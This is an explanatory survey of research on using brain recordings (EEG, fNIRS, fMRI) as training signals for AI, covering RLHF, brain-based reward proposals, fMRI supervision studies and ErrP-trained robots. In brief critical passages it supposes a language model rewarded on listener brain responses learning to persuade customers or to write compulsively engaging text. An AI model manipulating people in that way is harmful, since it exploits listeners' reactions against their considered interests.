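# Brain activity as a training signal for AI: experiments, consent, privacy and manipulation

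## What does it mean to train an AI system on brain activity?

Training an AI system on brain activity means using recordings of people's nervous systems, or predictions of those recordings, as part of the signal that adjusts the system's weights (its internal parameters). Researchers have tried it with robots, game-playing agents, simulated cars, speech models and language models. The experiments are small, typically with a few dozen volunteers at most. Nearly all of them record from outside the head, using electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up voltages at the scalp; functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull; or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs a large magnetic scanner. The recordings and anything derived from them are called neural data, though each statute on the subject defines the term differently.

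Most of this work modifies an existing technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and is hard to follow without it.

### Ordinary RLHF

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or considerate driving, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates the reward from people's judgments.

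*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps for applying it to language models. Developers first train a model to follow users' instructions. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

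People judge only the comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model then scores answers that no person has seen, and it can be wrong about them. The usual training objective therefore subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts far from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

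The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is:

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance that the judge prefers A. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 69%, because only the difference matters. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to give a high probability to the choices people made, using a loss equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. In this example, the loss is 0.37 if the judge chose A and 1.17 if the judge chose B, and the higher loss leads to a larger correction to the weights.

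Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use the separate reward model. Instead, the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula come from the policy's probabilities for each answer, measured against those of the starting model. Training directly on the human comparisons then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone to finish training a language model. Lambert describes it as one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Rewards computed from brain activity are candidates for RLHF, the part that depends on what people like, since checking answers with a program requires no human reaction.

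### What the devices measure

In the theoretical paper *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues for training large models on brain data and rates the recording methods as follows.

| | EEG | fNIRS | fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | High resolution | Medium | Low |
| Spatial detail | Low | Low to medium | High |
| Coverage | Cortex | Surface of the cortex | Whole brain |
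| Portable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost | Low | Medium | High |

EEG is fast because it measures electrical activity directly. Voltages appear at the scalp when many similarly oriented neurons are active together. For *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 electrodes 1,000 times a second while volunteers drove in a simulator. But currents spread through the tissue between neuron and electrode, which severely limits EEG's spatial accuracy, according to the review *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy*. Eye movements and muscles also contaminate the recording, so Zhuang and colleagues discarded every component of the signal that their software rated less than 50% likely to come from the brain.

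fMRI follows changes in blood flow and oxygen, which rise and fall with the activity of nearby neurons. It reaches deep structures such as the ventral striatum, a region that neuroscientists associate with the prediction of reward. A scan of the whole brain takes one to four seconds, according to Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, and the person has to lie still in a cold, noisy machine while it runs.

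fNIRS measures the same blood response with light. A source on the head sends near-infrared light into the tissue and a detector a short distance away catches what comes back; the amount missing at different wavelengths shows how much oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin lay on the path. *Applications and advances of combined fMRI-fNIRs techniques in brain functional research* puts its spatial resolution at one to three centimetres, and *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* notes that sensitivity remains limited beyond 1.5 to 2 centimetres beneath the skull. The deep reward regions are out of range. In return the wearer can sit, stand or walk. Skin colour and hair type can affect the accuracy of the reading, as *Multimodal approaches to investigating neural dynamics in cognition and related clinical conditions* points out, which would matter for whose reactions a system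 ends up learning from.

fMRI and fNIRS share a limit that no better sensor can remove, because blood reacts late. The response needs roughly two seconds to begin rising and five to six to peak, by the figures in *Coordinated Human Brainstem and Spinal Cord Networks during the Expectation of Pain*. *Assessment of Small Vessel Function Using 7T MRI* reports direct measurements after a half-second visual stimulus: in the comparison group of people without the disease under study, the response in the visual cortex began after 1.73 seconds on average and peaked after 4.31. *Applications and advances of combined fMRI-fNIRs techniques in brain functional research* credits fNIRS with precision that often reaches milliseconds. That cannot be true of the brain response, however fast the electronics.

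The delay makes it hard to tell during training which action a blood response belongs to. A game agent that acts ten times a second will have taken roughly forty or fifty more actions before the response to a given action peaks. To deal with this, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, cut their fNIRS recordings into overlapping windows, generally five to seven seconds long, and gave each window the label that applied at its end.

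### Surprise and error in the EEG

In much of the EEG work, researchers look for an event-related potential (ERP), a change in voltage that follows an event at a fixed delay. A single response is faint compared with the brain's ongoing activity, so neuroscientists usually average many trials to see its shape. To use the response as live feedback for a machine, software has to recognise it from one occurrence, without averaging.

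The most familiar ERP is the P300, or P3, a positive peak that Zhuang and colleagues place 300 to 500 milliseconds after the event. The classic way to produce it is the oddball experiment, in which a rare stimulus interrupts a series of common ones and evokes a larger response. Surprising stimuli can evoke a similar peak even when they are irrelevant to the person's task. A large P300 is therefore evidence that something was unexpected, but it does not show whether the person welcomed it.

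The error-related potential (ErrP) comes closer to a judgment. It appears when a person notices a mistake. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* traces its modern study to experiments in the early 1990s in which people made errors on fast choice tasks. A negative peak followed the wrong response by about 50 to 200 milliseconds, and a positive peak usually came next, at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Later experiments found related signals when a machine did something other than what a person had commanded, and when people watched another person or a machine make a mistake. Interface researchers use the watching version most because the volunteer only has to watch. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes ErrPs as attractive for training because people produce them automatically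 and involuntarily, so an experimenter can collect them without interrupting the task.

The ErrP has no fixed shape, however. Volunteers who watched a cursor showed peaks at about 200, 260 and 330 milliseconds, while those who watched a robot showed peaks at 300 and 400. Researchers typically isolate the signal by subtracting the average response to correct events from the average response to errors. The ErrP review cautions against assuming that every remaining peak reflects error processing, since some resemble the P300, a response to unexpected events. This has mostly not concerned designers of brain-machine interfaces, whose software only needs the responses to errors and correct events to differ. It matters more when the software's output is used as a reward, because if the software partly responds to surprise, a policy trained against it may learn to be predictable as well as, or instead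 of, correct.

### Four routes into training

Two kinds of model connect brain activity to the rest of a system. A decoder takes a recording and outputs a label, such as "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", with an error rate that depends on the device, the task and the person. An encoding model takes a stimulus, such as a sentence or a video frame, and predicts the brain response to it. Oota and colleagues note that researchers commonly fit both with ridge regression, a simple statistical method. Once fitted, an encoding model needs no further recordings, whereas a decoder needs someone wearing a sensor every time it runs.

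The oldest method uses a decoder to supply a reward in real time. A person watches an agent act, the decoder reads each brain response, and the learning algorithm lowers the value of actions that set off an error signal. Earlier systems treated each reading as a yes or a no. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a robot policy whose reward instead depends on the decoder's probability, so uncertain readings count for less than confident ones. Training can also use recorded signals. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), recorded fNIRS signals alter the reward, estimated long-run value and training priority of each step in a fixed set of past robot behaviour.

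Brain activity can also replace the clicks annotators use to mark which text they prefer. Harada and Oseki (2025) recorded EEG while people simply read text, inferred from it which text they preferred, and used those preferences to align a language model. An inferred preference can be used like any other preference label, in a Bradley-Terry reward model or in DPO, so the rest of the pipeline need not change. The dataset *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* contains EEG from 21 people who compared pairs of answers from a model that handles both images and text.

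With an encoding model, researchers can finish recording people's brain activity before they start training the policy. Zhuang and colleagues recorded drivers' EEG as the car in front braked without warning, sorted the trials by whether the ERP was strong or weak, and trained a small neural network to predict from images of the road which response a scene would provoke. They then trained a simulated car to drive, using a reward that combined this prediction with terms for collisions, idling and following distance. The prediction has a weight of −1, so a scene with a 90% predicted chance of a strong response lowers the reward by 0.9. The researchers chose to penalise strong responses because they took them as a sign of difficulty, but the ERP itself doesn't show that a scene is bad.

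Donoso proposes a formula for language models that covers measured and predicted responses alike. To the ordinary RLHF objective it adds one term:

reward-model score + α × brain signal − β × drift from the starting model

Here the brain signal is a single number taken from brain regions that neuroscientists link to value, and α sets its weight. Donoso allows the number to be either measured or predicted. The policy writes far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner, so at scale the number would have to be predicted, just as RLHF needs a reward model to predict human ratings.

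The remaining route uses brain recordings as extra supervision for a model's internal representations, not as a measure of the listener's approval or enjoyment. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) started with speech models already trained on 960 hours of audio. They took a public fMRI dataset of people listening to stories from a radio show and paired each scan with the preceding ten seconds of audio, eight of which allowed for the lag in the blood response. They trained the models to predict activity at about 30,000 points in the hearing and language areas, using the prediction error to update less than 1% of the weights. The tuned models did better on tasks that depend on meaning. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) similarly reports that tuning one layer of another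 speech model on brain recordings increased the information about meaning in that layer.

### Brain signals at run time only

A system can respond to brain activity without learning anything from it. Spelling devices for people who cannot type have used ErrPs for years to cancel a letter when the user's EEG shows that it was the wrong one. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. A person looks at a generated image while a decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied. If the probability is at least 50%, the system keeps the image. Otherwise, a language model rewrites the prompt and the generator tries again, up to a set number of rounds. The decoder was trained beforehand, but the image generator and the language model do not change during use, so the next user gets the same models.

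Donoso cites an EEG experiment on image generation by Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence for using neural signals in alignment. This design can show that a brain signal can steer a fixed model, which is a weaker result than training one. However, the recordings remain after the session, so they could still be used for training later. To build their decoder, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,300 trials of EEG alongside people's stated satisfaction, and a developer who wanted labels for a reward model would need similar data.

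## What could brain activity add to human ratings, and what has fMRI shown so far?

A rating in ordinary RLHF records which of two answers a person chose and little else. It leaves out how easy the choice was, which sentence the person disliked, and whether they were still paying attention after two hundred pairs. Proponents of brain data hope that recording people's brain activity while they rate answers could supply some of this information.

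Proponents of using brain activity as a training signal for AI have so far mostly argued for the idea without testing it. Researchers who train models on fMRI data have usually had a different aim, improving a model's internal representations. In the clearest case of an fMRI response serving as a reward, ten people watched a flickering checkerboard.

### Donoso's case for recording annotators

Donoso made the argument in detail in January 2026. He works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he probably has a commercial interest in the idea.

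Donoso uses B(t) for a person's brain activity over time and A(t) for their observable actions, such as writing, speaking or clicking. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so he treats A as a projection of B that leaves out much of the detail. Scanners and electrodes capture an approximation of B, which he calls B\*(t). He hypothesizes that B\* contains parts of B that never show up in A, such as hesitation, effort and the value of an option the person rejected. If so, models trained on B\* as well as ordinary data could learn from those parts.

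Brains almost certainly hold more information than behaviour reveals, but a headset or scanner may not pick up the extra information, and it may have little to do with what people value. Donoso borrows a useful test from Mineault and colleagues, under which brain data are worth collecting if they cost less than behavioural data or contain information people cannot express through behaviour. Several items on his list seem to fail this test, since annotators can say how confident they are and software can time their clicks. Brain recordings should therefore be compared with a better questionnaire, but Donoso mostly compares them with ordinary ratings.

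*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, had already listed fine-tuning AI systems on brain data as one of several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Donoso added to this idea by matching particular weaknesses of large models to particular brain regions, on four levels.

| Level | Weakness in current models | Examples of brain regions | Existing research, as Donoso rates it |
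|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Fragile handling of images and sounds | Visual cortex, auditory cortex | Medium |
| Valuation | Imperfect alignment with human values | Ventral striatum, ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Low |
| Execution | Limited reasoning and planning | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex | Very low |
| Integration | Shallow concepts, invented facts | Inferior frontal gyrus, temporo-parietal junction | Low |

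For perception and language, researchers can train a model to match the activity of a whole region without deciding what that activity means. For valuation and execution, they must first decide what a signal represents, such as expected reward or doubt about a step in an argument. Donoso's two proposed methods depend on such interpretations.

### Brain signals for ratings and for reasoning

Donoso's formula for adding a brain signal to the RLHF objective is part of a method he calls reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB). Annotators would rate answers as they do now, but while wearing an EEG headset or lying in a scanner. He expects the headset to add little to the cost of a rating session.

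Brain activity could also guide training without being used directly as a reward. Donoso also suggests using signs of confidence to weight ratings, so that a hesitant choice counts for less. Signs of novelty could flag surprising answers for further rating. A reward model could learn to predict brain responses alongside ratings, which might make it more robust. With an eye tracker, developers could link a reaction to the passage that caused it.

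Weighting ratings by confidence looks like the safest of these options. The person still chooses which answer is better, so a bad brain reading only gives that choice too much or too little weight. If the signal goes directly into the reward, a bad reading can push the model towards the worse answer.

The method for reasoning, chain of thought from human brain (CoTHB), is more speculative. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes while working through a problem. People would follow or continue a piece of reasoning while researchers recorded their brains, and the model would receive a score for each proposed next step:

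reward-model score for the step − β × drift from the starting model − γ × brain signal

Here the brain signal counts as evidence that the step is unreliable, and γ sets the size of the penalty. If every available next step receives a heavy penalty, the model could go back and try another route. Donoso takes some of the relevant signals from a 2014 study he co-authored. In that study, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was active when participants returned to an earlier rule, and the ventral striatum was active when they confirmed a new one.

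Hard problems can take people hours or days, much longer than anyone can spend in a scanner. Donoso suggests breaking the reasoning into short pieces and hopes that what the model learns from them carries over. His follow-up, *Toward a Reasoning Curriculum for Brain-Trained Foundation Models*, proposes starting with narrow experiments and moving gradually towards open-ended ones. The choice of signal is also difficult. Donoso writes that the anterior cingulate cortex combines information about rewards, errors and conflict, so a penalty based on its activity might fall on steps that are hard to follow rather than wrong.

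Donoso presents both methods as frameworks for later experiments and has not trained a model with either. He suggests that early tests could avoid the cost of new scans by using brain responses predicted by systems such as Meta's TRIBE v2. He warns, however, that the recordings used to train such systems may not cover the signals that matter for valuation.

### Rewarding a model for its effect on the listener

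Another 2026 proposal, reinforcement learning from brain feedback (RLbF), is about conversation. It is based on the idea that RLHF trains a model in what to say but gives it no information about how the words affect the listener as they arrive. EEG is fast enough that it might track these effects within a single reply.

The proposal treats conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision problems in which an agent cannot see the state it is trying to influence and must estimate it from noisy evidence. Here the hidden state is the listener's state of mind, and the evidence is EEG. Training would begin with ordinary fine-tuning, continue with calibrating the software that predicts the listener's state, and end with reinforcement learning. The reward combines prediction accuracy, "cognitive resonance", and objectives set by the application.

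The proponents have built a prototype and outlined how they would evaluate it. Their untested hypothesis is that a model trained this way would keep its communication skills when users no longer wear a headset, which would make the method much more practical. The third component is also very open, since an application's objective could be for a pupil to understand fractions or for a customer to buy a subscription. The proponents list the boundary between empathic and persuasive computing among the ethical questions.

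### Does a brain response show what a person prefers?

RLHB would be of little use if brain responses to an answer did not track what people want. Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel tested a version of this assumption in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014). Volunteers looked at pictures of snack foods in an fMRI scanner without choosing anything, and later chose between pairs of the foods. The researchers fitted models linking the earlier brain responses to the later choices, then used these models to predict choices about new foods and choices by new groups of people. They concluded that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach was feasible, but that does not show it could replace asking people what they want.

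In a similar task, reported in *Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012), people chose between two packaged foods, and patterns of brain activity measured with fMRI predicted their choices with up to 61.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The striatum responded more strongly to preferred packages, but the patterns that reached this accuracy came from a frontal region that earlier work had linked to healthy food choices and from a region involved in vision. A visual region might predict choices simply because the preferred packages looked different or held people's gaze for longer.

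Labels with that error rate would be expensive to use. Take the earlier example, in which a judge has a 69% chance of preferring answer A. If brain-derived labels match the judge's real choice 61.2% of the time and the errors are random, answer A will win only 54% of the labelled comparisons:

0.69 × 0.612 + 0.31 × 0.388 ≈ 0.54

A's margin above 50% shrinks from 19 percentage points to about 4. To measure it with the same relative precision, developers would need roughly twenty times as many comparisons, and each comparison would require a scan instead of a click.

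Donoso reasonably replies that training a model can draw on averages over many people, so it can tolerate noise that would make a device meant to respond to one user unusable. But averaging removes only random errors. If everyone's brain responds more strongly to novel answers, good or bad, adding volunteers will only make the measurement of novelty more precise.

### Wanting and liking

Even a very accurate measure of activity in the brain's reward regions might measure the wrong thing. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues distinguish "wanting", the motivation to get something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but experiments on rats can separate them. Rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food, yet their faces still show signs of pleasure when experimenters put sugar in their mouths. Raising dopamine can make rats work harder for a sweet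 reward without increasing those signs. Similarly, people with addictions may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

Donoso names the ventral striatum as a possible source for the training reward, and he emphasises its role in reward prediction and motivation. That sounds closer to wanting than to liking. A language model trained to raise this signal might learn to write text that people feel drawn to keep reading, whether or not they are glad to have read it. Neither wanting nor liking is quite what alignment researchers are looking for if they aim to build systems that people would still approve of after some thought.

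Ratings have a similar problem, because people can click on the answer that flatters them, though a rater who notices the flattery can decide against it. Donoso considers it an advantage that some valuation signals need no voluntary action or intent, which in his view gives them "a degree of objectivity and immediacy". But it also means the person cannot correct a first reaction before it becomes training data.

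### Reverse inference

Reverse inference is reasoning from activity in a brain region back to a mental state, such as concluding that someone feels rewarded because their ventral striatum is active. In the experiments behind such conclusions, researchers give people a reward and see which regions respond, which tells them how likely the activity is given the reward. To use the activity as a training signal, developers need to know how likely the reward is given the activity, which also depends on what else makes the region respond.

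For example, suppose people like half of a model's answers, and a brain region responds to 80% of the answers they like and 10% of those they dislike. People then like 89% of the answers the region responds to. If it still responds to 80% of the liked answers but also to 40% of the disliked ones, the figure drops to 67%.

In his survey of the literature, Donoso links the ventral striatum to predicted reward, but also to mental and physical effort, novelty-seeking and the confirmation of a new rule. He acknowledges that reverse inference "is not straightforward", but cites researchers who argue that it can be valid and that its reliability can be measured and improved. His main remedy is to record several regions at once and correct for novelty, effort and similar influences.

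This could work, but it needs fMRI, because the cheap EEG headsets that make RLHB look practical would miss the striatum and the other deep regions on Donoso's list. He hopes that software will eventually predict fMRI activity from EEG well enough to cover those regions.

Calibration is also a problem, because researchers find out whether a brain signal tracks preference by comparing it with choices or ratings, as Smith and Van der Laan did. When the signal and the rating disagree, that comparison cannot show that the signal is the better guide. A fairer test would use later evidence, such as asking people a week afterwards which answer had helped them. The recording would have added information if brain activity predicted that later verdict better than the original rating and the person's stated confidence combined.

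### fMRI as extra supervision

Most training experiments with fMRI avoid these problems because they use the recording as extra supervision, as Moussa and Toneva's work on speech models does, rather than as a verdict. Donoso cites studies going back to 2018 that used fMRI to improve object recognition, and later ones on sound and language, some with only six or eight participants.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained one language model to match brain activity less well and compared it with a control model whose match was preserved. On more than 200 datasets, the first model did significantly worse than the control, particularly at tasks involving meaning and grammar. A third model, tuned to match brain activity better, consistently beat the control on those tasks. This is good evidence that the features of a language model that predict brain activity are also useful for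 language. It doesn't establish whether brain recordings are a sensible way to teach those features, compared with more text.

The largest recent test of fMRI on reasoning comes from Peking University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) used public recordings of ten adults solving 70 short logic problems. Many of the words were invented so that neither people nor models could rely on knowledge of the world. For example, if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, then Ken is pink.

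For each participant and each of a set of middle layers in the model, the researchers fitted a linear map from the model's activity to the person's brain response to the same problem. They then selected problems that the model got wrong and the participant got right, and calculated how the model's activity would have to change for its mapped version to look more like the brain response. During training, they combined this with ordinary supervision from the correct answers:

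loss = error on the correct answer − λ × similarity to the brain responses

They tried it on ten models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On new problems of the same kind, adding the fMRI term raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points over training on correct answers alone, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4 points. This average is a better guide to the method's effect than the gain of up to 13 points mentioned in the abstract. The larger figure compares the best of five runs with fMRI (83.7%) to the best of five without it (70.5%), for one 7-billion-parameter model on a different type of logic problem.

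When Xiao and colleagues replaced the fMRI data with random numbers, the models still outperformed those trained on correct answers alone, but by significantly less than with real fMRI data. A coded version of the correct answers worked no better than random numbers. So some of the benefit comes from the procedure itself, which constrains the model's middle layers, and the rest comes from the brain recordings.

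Instead of scanning people, researchers could use a program to generate more logic problems along with their answers. Xiao and colleagues tested this for one model by adding up to 192 generated problems to the original 70, and fMRI still helped. The result would be more impressive if fMRI also helped after adding thousands of problems, which a program could easily generate.

In a separate experiment, the researchers pushed the model's activity in the brain-derived direction while it was answering, without changing its weights. This corrected every wrong answer in the six models they tested. That figure overstates the method's success because the software checked every five steps whether the answer had become correct and stopped when it had. The researchers also counted an answer as corrected if any one participant's recording worked. Random signals corrected fewer answers under the same procedure,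 so the recordings did contribute. When the researchers averaged the successful directions and applied them to new problems, four models improved and two did not. In a further check, a similar push turned up to 37.6% of initially correct answers into wrong ones.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the models explained about 76% of the explainable variation in the reasoning regions of the brain. Within a single type of problem, this fell to about 27%, and they attribute most of the drop to how easy the two types are to tell apart. Both percentages are relative to a ceiling that allows for noise in the scans, which was a correlation of about 0.26 for all problems together and slightly higher for each type. The underlying correlations were therefore roughly 0.2 and 0.08. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a stricter set of checks for alignment with the brain. None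 of the language-model representations it tested passed, and control explanations accounted for the apparent successes.

### An attempt with moral judgments

Logic problems have correct answers, and the recordings contain nothing about what the participants approved of. An earlier experiment came closer to human values. It used public fMRI recordings of people who read short descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each on a four-point scale. The researchers fine-tuned four language models from the older BERT family on these recordings and on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, to test whether the models would do better than with ETHICS alone.

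Fine-tuning on the scans produced no consistent improvement. One model gained about 1 point on the harder test questions and 2.5 on the standard ones, which was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned models also did not get better at predicting people's brain responses to the scenarios. The training seems to have failed to get the information in the scans into the models, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that information would have improved their moral judgment. Here too, the recordings were an extra training target and not a reward.

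### fMRI as a reward

Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, used a brain response as a reward in real time. Ten participants lay in a scanner and watched a checkerboard that flickered for five seconds and then disappeared for eleven. A simple reinforcement-learning program chose the checkerboard's contrast and flicker speed. Its reward was the strength of the response in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. After each trial, the program updated its estimate of which settings produced the strongest response.

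The researchers call their method reinforcement learning via brain feedback (RLBF). It is unrelated to the similarly named proposal for conversation. They were motivated partly by the problem of reverse inference. They chose a brain region and searched for the stimulus that drives it most, rather than choosing a stimulus and looking for the region that responds.

Each run had 35 sixteen-second trials and lasted a little over nine minutes. All twenty runs, two per participant, ended with the program favouring the highest contrast, as earlier research on vision would predict. The preferred flicker speed was much less stable. Gallitto and colleagues report an average of 18 flickers a second, give or take 10, but in individual runs the program settled on the fastest setting eleven times, the slowest eight times and a middle one once. For six of the ten participants, the two runs ended on different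 speeds. The researchers had also used the first three participants' data to adjust the program, so those participants' runs were not an independent test.

Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can use slow, noisy fMRI signals to find a strong effect within minutes. The program found the contrast that stimulated the visual cortex most because the reward measured that response. Nobody asked the participants whether they enjoyed looking at it. Gallitto and colleagues suggest that later versions could generate text, video or music to relieve pain or anxiety. That would require a reward based on a brain signal that reliably indicates relief, which is much harder to identify than the visual cortex's response to a checkerboard.

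## Can robots, game agents and simulated cars learn from brain responses?

They can, at least in simple tasks. Volunteers have taught a cursor and a real robot arm to reach targets using only the error responses that software detected in their EEG as feedback. Harder tasks need far more feedback than a person can provide, so researchers have mostly replaced live feedback with old recordings, simulated responses, or the predictions of a trained network. This makes it harder to tell how much the brain data contributed.

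Most of this work uses the error-related potential (ErrP). The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* notes that writing a reward function can take expert knowledge of the task and its surroundings. But a person watching a robot can often see that a move is wrong without being able to write the rule it broke.

### The loop, step by step

A person who knows the goal watches an agent make a move, such as shifting a cursor one square to the left. Software extracts the next second or two of EEG, and a decoder estimates the probability that this segment contains an error-related potential (ErrP). A simple rule converts that probability into a reward, for example −1 if the decoder detects an error and 0 if it doesn't. The learning algorithm then revises its estimate of how good that move is from that position.

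In Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, the revision is:

new value = old value + step size × (reward + discounted value of the best next move − old value)

Suppose all values start at zero and the step size is 0.1. A move's value falls to −0.1 the first time the move sets off the error signal and to −0.19 the second time. The agent comes to prefer moves with higher values. It can still learn even if the decoder makes quite a few mistakes, provided the decoder detects errors more often after wrong moves than after right ones.

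*Error-related Potential driven Reinforcement Learning for adaptive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues, 2025) explains why ErrPs suit reinforcement learning. An ErrP shows that something went wrong but not what should have happened instead. It can therefore provide the score that reinforcement learning needs, but not the right answer that supervised learning requires.

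### Experiments with a person in the loop

In 2015, researchers reported running the whole loop with 12 volunteers in three experiments. The volunteers watched a cursor on a line of nine positions, then a simulated robot arm that could reach 13 positions, and finally a real arm with the same 13 positions. Only the volunteer knew which position was the target.

Each experiment began with calibration. The volunteer watched about 350 moves, a fifth of them deliberately wrong, and the software learned to recognise that person's ErrPs. Calibration took 25 minutes on average. The device then started again from random behaviour and made 100 moves for each target, learning from the EEG after every move. Whenever it reached the target, the software moved it to a different position.

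The decoders classified only 72% to 74% of moves correctly, but the devices still learned. They reached the target about 12 or 13 times per run, compared with 2.3 times for a device moving at random. By the end, the cursor needed about 1.2 times the minimum number of moves, and the arms needed about twice the minimum. The arms performed equally well on targets that had not appeared during calibration.

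The researchers also checked whether the decoder was picking up eye movements, which differ when a device moves left or right. When they used the same decoder to tell directions apart, it did no better than chance. This makes the experiment good evidence that a person's evaluation, as read from EEG, can by itself train a machine. But the tasks were tiny. The cursor had at most 18 combinations of position and move to learn about and the arms at most 52, so a hundred noisy readings were enough to make a lot of progress.

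In a 2017 experiment that came closer to ordinary robot use, volunteers controlled a robot arm with three hand gestures, and the arm had to learn which gesture meant left, right or forward. The reward, again based only on EEG, was 1 if the decoder found no ErrP in either of two overlapping stretches of the recording, and 0 otherwise.

Seven people used a simulated arm and seven used a real one; two people did both. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91% in simulation and 90% with the real robot, where individual scores ranged from 73% to 98%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of errors detected and the percentage of correct actions recognized. It is the right measure here because only one calibration trial in nine contained an error. A decoder that never detected an error would be right 89% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

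In simulation, the arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session. The real arm also made fewer mistakes later in its session, but that part had only 15 actions and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. The researchers also trained the algorithm before each session, using three examples of each gesture from another person and perfect simulated feedback. When they skipped this step with one volunteer, learning remained stable.

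### Getting by with less feedback

A person can give a few hundred readings in a session, but a robot that moves freely may need hundreds of thousands of practice steps. One solution is to use the brain signal only to get learning started. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) describes a navigation agent that first learned a rough policy from people's ErrPs, then improved through ordinary reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, which arrives only at rare events such as reaching the goal. The researchers chose the method by first simulating a person whose feedback was wrong at various rates. With real EEG, the agent outperformed agents trained only on sparse rewards or on richer rewards.

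The follow-up, *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020), reduced the amount of feedback needed and moved to a task that involved reaching around an obstacle in three dimensions. Researchers have also tried to reduce calibration. ErrPs vary between tasks, but *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* argues that machine learning can still recognise them. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), a decoder trained on one simple navigation game worked on others it had not been trained on.

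### The car that slowed for interesting objects

In *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) wanted a car to learn what its passenger liked looking at. They used pupil size, how long people looked at an object, and the P300, an EEG peak that follows unexpected or notable events.

The simulated car followed another vehicle past alleys, some containing objects. It received +1 for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind the lead vehicle and −10 for leaving that range. Being near an object that the system classed as interesting added 3, and being near any other object subtracted 1. After training, the car kept interesting objects in view about 20% longer. This worked with data from eight of the ten people. For the other two, the classifier had marked at least 95% of the uninteresting objects as interesting too, so the rewards for the two kinds of object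 barely differed.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which people moved through a virtual street and counted objects in a category the experimenters had assigned, such as grand pianos. "Interesting" therefore meant only that an object belonged to the assigned category.

This car also learned without anyone riding in it. Shih and colleagues represented each person by two rates, how often the system recognised a target and how often it mistook something else for one, and used those rates to generate the car's rewards at random. The experiment shows that a driving agent can cope with rewards about as noisy as those from EEG and eye tracking. But the agent never had to find out what a passenger cared about, because its view of the road already showed targets and other objects in different shades.

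### From yes-or-no errors to graded ones

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, three researchers at Korea University tested a reward based on the decoder's confidence. The reward is 1 − p, where p is the decoder's probability of an ErrP, so a move that looks certainly wrong gets 0 and one that looks equally likely to be right or wrong gets 0.5.

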